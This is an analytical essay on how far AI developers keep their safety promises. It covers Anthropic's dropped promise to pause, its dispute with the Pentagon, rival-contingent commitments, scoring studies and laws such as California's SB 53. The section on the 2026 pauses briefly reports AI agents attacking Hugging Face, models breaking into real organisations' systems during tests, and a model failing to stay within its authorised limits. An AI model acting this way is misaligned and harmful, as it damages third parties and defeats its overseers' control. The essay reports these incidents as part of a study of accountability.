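Despite the statement, the shares opened at a price that valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, about a third above the $1.5 trillion valuation at which it had sold them. Investors may have ignored the criticism, or they may have expected a company with fewer restrictions to earn more. Either way, they are unreliable enforcers of a safety promise. Researchers could punish a breach more effectively by working elsewhere, but any effect would take longer to show.

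On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to pressure. It is hard to hold him to this promise because it names no act that the company must take or avoid. If Anthropic releases a model early, he can say he judged it safe and nobody pressed him. The company has also given itself strong reasons to keep up with competitors. According to thezvi, its central business plan is to have AI help build better AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

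### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic made more specific promises about military use, and in February 2026 the US government tested them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to remove its restrictions on how the military could use Claude, its AI model, or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth then sanctioned the company under two government supply-chain laws, according to askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*.

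The contract was worth less than 1% of the $35 billion in revenue that Anthropic earned in the year to September 2026. The sanctions threatened much more, since they could also drive away companies that sell to the military, and Anthropic had to decide without knowing whether a court would help. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a ruling on 27 August that the sanctions were unlawful retaliation. If that ruling stands, the courts will have made it less damaging for Anthropic to keep its promise, but only after the company had borne the risk for six months.

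The promise was also unusually easy to check, because it named particular uses and the customer publicly asked Anthropic to break it. Staff and other customers would have known immediately if the company had given in. Refusing may even have helped Anthropic recruit. The episode therefore doesn't show how the company would behave if a breach were profitable and hard to see.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Amodei included the dispute in a list of costly choices he had made for the mission, along with the delayed release of a powerful model and a gift of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. The blogger agrees that these choices were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company's hand in several cases. Critics have their own list, which includes the abandoned promise to pause. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and dropped that promise in the same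 month. This fits the reputation model, because pausing alone could have cost Anthropic its place in the race. It also fits Anthropic honestly concluding that pausing alone would do little good while its rivals continued.

The dispute reveals little about the trust, which Anthropic designed to withstand pressure from investors. Here the pressure came from a government, and the founders resisted it. The trust has not yet clashed publicly with the shareholders or the founders. The hardest test would come if the trust's directors ordered Anthropic to hold back its best model while the founders, most of the staff and the investors all wanted to release it. The trust could support its directors, but the founders and employees might then try to overrule it, and nobody outside the company knows whether they would succeed.

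## Company safety policies and the laws that enforce them

The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was part of its safety policy, a published statement of which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Most leading American developers have written their own policies like this and can change them, but since January 2026 a California law has required the largest developers to follow what they publish.

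### Triggers instead of dates

Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes if-then commitments. A company promises that if a model has capability X, the company will delay it until safeguards Y are in place.

Suppose one of Tarn's directors thinks a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is two years away, while another thinks it is twenty. They won't agree on a date for buying expensive security, but both can promise to have it in place before such a model exists. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) notes that companies can likewise adopt these commitments without agreeing on whether major risks are imminent.

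With a trigger, a company doesn't have to predict a date, but somebody still has to decide whether a model has capability X, and the company may find that it can't put safeguards Y in place. Anthropic ran into both problems.

### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more capable models. PC Gamer quotes the policy's promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's progress outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the promise covered deployment as well as development and remained in the policy through version 2.2.

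Other terms changed earlier, as the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records.

| Version | Promise to pause | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Made | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Kept | Anthropic argues the case for each model instead of using tests fixed in advance |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Kept | Anthropic no longer has to define the tests for the next safety level ahead of time |
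| 2.2, May 2025 | Kept | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Dropped | Public goals, regular risk reports and promises that depend on competitors |

Anthropic gave plausible reasons for the earlier changes. It said, for example, that fixed tests can miss new risks or be stricter than the danger requires. But each change also made it easier for the company to conclude that it didn't have to pause. In May 2025, Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and it relaxed the security standard that same month, just as the company had to meet it. It explained this by saying that the main threat came from large numbers of users getting round a model's restrictions, and that few employees were capable of stealing the model.

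Version 3.0 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic promises to produce a risk report every three to six months, which its regular staff can read in full, and to get outside review in some cases. Outsiders will therefore learn more about the risks of Anthropic's models, but they no longer have the promise about what Anthropic will do if those risks are too high.

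Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests were much less conclusive than it had expected. Its models passed the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended. For instance, if a company releases a model every four months and spends nine months studying one of them, it will have released two newer models by the time the study ends.

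Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly, and that companies might not be able to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which called the highest level of security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) "currently not possible". The policy adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

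The company clearly learned something from the problem with the tests. That problem justifies changing the triggers, but a company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could still pause. The difficulty of the safeguards doesn't show that the promise was mistaken, because the promise was meant for the case where safeguards weren't ready. The case for dropping it therefore depends mainly on the argument about rivals. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, but it had hoped that governments would help to coordinate safeguards by the time its models became this capable. That they didn't is new information, but it also puts a company that pauses alone at a greater disadvantage, so the change could reflect learning, temptation or both.

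The timing is inconclusive. Anthropic says it changed the policy before reaching the higher levels, and that no careful developer had yet needed to pause alone. But it also says its models had clearly approached some of the thresholds, so the stakes weren't low when it made the change.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless. The blogger asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Semafor quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred flexible responses to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the Greek story, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will beg for release when he hears the Sirens. The board member's objection would be a good one if the company had tied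 itself to the wrong mast, but critics think it simply heard the Sirens.

Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both the board and the trust must approve a risk report if the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway. But the board can delete that requirement without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

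### Promises that depend on rivals

AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' commitments, has a suggestion for safety measures that would be costly and ineffective for one company alone. The company should promise to take the measure if it gets assurance that all its main competitors will too, and explain what would count as assurance. Anthropic now makes three promises that depend on its competitors:

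- If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will do at least as well as they do, and delay if necessary.
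- If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these requires a delay in a close race with a careless competitor. The second promise can also fail because of a single company. If four competitors each have an independent 80% chance of meeting the condition, all four meet it only 41% of the time. Two companies could even make this promise to each other and both keep it without good safeguards, because neither would have the evidence that triggers it.

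OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company may lower its safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

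As written, OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's promises when the facts are unclear. OpenAI has to "rigorously confirm" what a rival has done before it lowers its safeguards, so the safeguards stay in place if it can't find out. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and may continue without it.

But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether it has met its conditions, after recommendations from its Safety Advisory Group. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also provides little protection if the rival is very careless. If OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a rival's rated 2, OpenAI could reduce its own to 3 and still be more protective. It would also have to show that the overall risk hadn't meaningfully increased, but this is easier to argue when a rival has already raised the risk. If four companies each add one percentage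 point of risk and argue that it is negligible, together they add four points.

### Changes that readers can't find

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety policies of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the policy. In Anthropic's revision from version 2.2 to 3.0, 56 of the 60 material changes did one of these.

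Zhu also checked whether readers could learn about each change, including additions, from the company's own account of the revision. In the eight revisions that came with an account, companies did not mention 30% of the changes. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not what had changed or in which direction. Companies failed to clearly report 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings.

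Google DeepMind, for example, had partly defined one threshold as a model doubling the pace of AI progress. It removed that figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its revisions, but didn't publish one for version 3.0. According to Zhu, Anthropic didn't mention in its account of that revision that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

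These counts don't distinguish between a company correcting a mistake and a company giving in to the temptation to weaken a promise. If Tarn deleted its broken test, that would count as a weakening even if everyone agreed the test was useless. Deleting a promise to pause also counts the same as slightly narrowing a list of tests. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, did much of the coding, and no independent human coder checked Zhu's judgements. Zhu doesn't claim that companies hide changes deliberately, but anyone who relies on a company's own summary of a new policy will probably miss some of the promises it has weakened.

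### Scoring companies against their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company has outsiders test its models for dangers. For each company and item, two researchers separately looked for proof in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

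| Company | Share of the 30 items met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was 53%. They did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in their summary and 22.9% later in the paper, but the company scores they describe fit the lower figure. They also found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly shared non-public safety information with the government, and that no company had done enough to help citizens understand the technology.

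The companies scored highest on the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images, but that score overstates their effort. Half of them met the commitment without doing anything, because they didn't make models that generate audio or images.

A company that kept its promise can still score low if it published no proof. The companies had promised to publish reports on only some of these subjects, and a company has a good reason not to tell thieves how it protects its models. A high score is also weak evidence that the promise changed anything. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, for example, but they would probably have done so anyway to attract customers. None of the 30 items tests whether a company would give up a profitable model to keep its promise.

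Scores for the safety policies themselves are much lower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve policies with good risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would score 54%. Many commitments were so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them.

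The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, covers companies' practices as well as their promises. Seven experts gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and the five other companies a D- or an F. The reviewers found that all four leading companies had weakened or voided promises to pause. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) offers an explanation, arguing that when one developer lowers its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

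Anthropic came first in the index despite dropping its promise, because the grades also average in research, openness and many other things. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stricter limits on AI, so the grades are not neutral, though the panel set them independently. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, just before the companies began to pause.

### The pauses of 2026

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Both companies stopped some of their work over the next two months, according to their own announcements and reports by Reuters, Axios and the Associated Press.

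| When | Who | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Early August | OpenAI | Internal work on its new model, Astra, that didn't meet stricter controls |
| August | OpenAI | One kind of training for its latest models, for two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and some higher-risk training environments for several weeks |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools |
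| Late September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests |

Anthropic paused this work about six months after dropping its promise to pause, so a company can stop without such a promise. But these pauses differ from the one Anthropic promised in 2023, which was meant to come before any harm, even if rivals carried on. In 2026 the companies had already caused harm, and they had more reason to stop because they faced possible lawsuits, investigations and embarrassment from another incident. The two largest rivals were also slowing down at about the same time, so each probably lost less ground by pausing.

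OpenAI's written framework requires extra safeguards during development, not only before release, for any model that reaches or is likely to reach the "Critical" level of danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, placed a model at that level for the first time, because of Astra's hacking ability. The company had said in August that it couldn't rule this out. The requirement left the choice of safeguards to OpenAI, but staff who wanted stricter controls could cite it.

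OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. The known changes made OpenAI's practice stricter, even though the company was revising its rules just as they began to restrict its best model and might have been tempted to loosen them. According to Constantin, new monitoring increased computing needs by about 20%, which a company looking for an excuse to continue would have avoided.

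Outsiders can't tell how much the written term mattered in the pauses of 2026 compared with fear of lawsuits, pressure from staff or sincere alarm, because all of them favoured a pause. A better test would be a case in which a company's policy required it to stop and everything else favoured continuing.

Without a written promise, the company also decides when a pause ends. In September OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards, but outsiders had no agreed test for checking this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a stricter process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and before it is released to the public. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the foundation's safety committee "may" oversee them, so it is unclear when either must be involved.

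On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. *Who Can Say No?* reports that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported the general direction but did not make the same pledge.

These pledges are more useful than another promise to be careful, because people inside the company can see facts that it leaves out of its announcements. In Han and colleagues' model of a race between developers, agreements worked partly because each side could tell when the other had cheated. Embedded evaluators could supply some of that knowledge if they can publish what they find and the company can't remove them for it. The pledges include no penalty for a company that ends the access. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies (2026)* cites an assessment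 of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. At least one outside organisation has therefore examined an important question there, though a single assessment is less than permanent access.

### Laws that hold companies to their own words

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, lets each company write most of its own obligations. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Zhu explains that developers who make a material change to their framework have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The act protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law, though most other staff get less protection.

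Suppose Tarn publishes its limit of 50 networks under the act and secretly trains a model that scores 58. The state's attorney general can now sue, whereas before the act a journalist could only have written about it. But the board can still raise the limit to 60 without anyone's permission, train the model, and explain the change within the next 30 days. The act leaves the public to judge a company that openly weakens its policy in this way.

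The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic earned every 15 minutes in the year before its listing. But the fine isn't the only deterrent. A lawsuit could harm a company much more through lost trust, and the attorney general can use it to bring facts to light.

Companies have responded by keeping two sets of documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how it meets SB 53 and the European Union's rules, and the document says the older Preparedness Framework will continue to cover practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Keeping them separate makes sense because the laws define catastrophic risk in their own way and a company may want its own policy to cover more. But a law that punishes companies for breaking their promises gives them a reason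 to promise less in the document it covers. If only the compliance document counts as the legal framework, a company can put its boldest promises in the other one and drop them without breaking the publication rules.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to review their framework at least once a year, and to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, explaining how and why it changed. Zhu thinks neither this nor the California rule is precise enough, because a company can satisfy both with a general summary. In the study, companies failed to clearly report 60% of the changes in revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% in those made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made reporting worse, but there is no sign yet that it helped. Zhu suggests requiring a list of every material change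 and its direction, which would be little extra work for companies.

The legal deadlines may have had more effect on how much companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that five of the largest Western developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in most cases in California. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Audits could be important because a state that relies on a company's own reports finds out about a breach only if the company admits it, an employee reports it or something goes visibly wrong.

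### When governments change their minds

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

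Like the commitments of 2023, the accord has no procedure for checking whether companies keep it. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the companies that make them and let the public verify the results. An outside auditor would help with verification, but only if the findings become public. A company that breaks the accord risks only its reputation and the president's goodwill, so it has less to fear than a company that violates SB 53.

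Laws can change, as company policies can. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, and the first of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A new law that took effect six days earlier postponed them by 16 months and others by a year, as the National Law Review reported. Supporters of the delay said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, while opponents blamed industry lobbying. The same disagreement arises when a company changes its safety policy, and in either case both explanations could be true.

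The European Commission had to propose the delay publicly, and the European Parliament and national governments had to agree to it, which took about eight months. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could drop the promise to pause as soon as it had consulted the trust. But postponing a legal deadline just before it arrives penalises the companies that spent money to meet it, and may lead them to wait next time.

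The federal government could override the American state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court can strike one down, and Congress can replace state laws with a national one. Congress could also make the rules stricter, for example through the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026 and cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*. Companies therefore don't know whether California's SB 53 will still apply in a few years, or whether a stricter or weaker law will have replaced it. A company that expects a weaker law has little reason to build its internal procedures around SB 53, unless its staff or customers would object if it later abandoned them.
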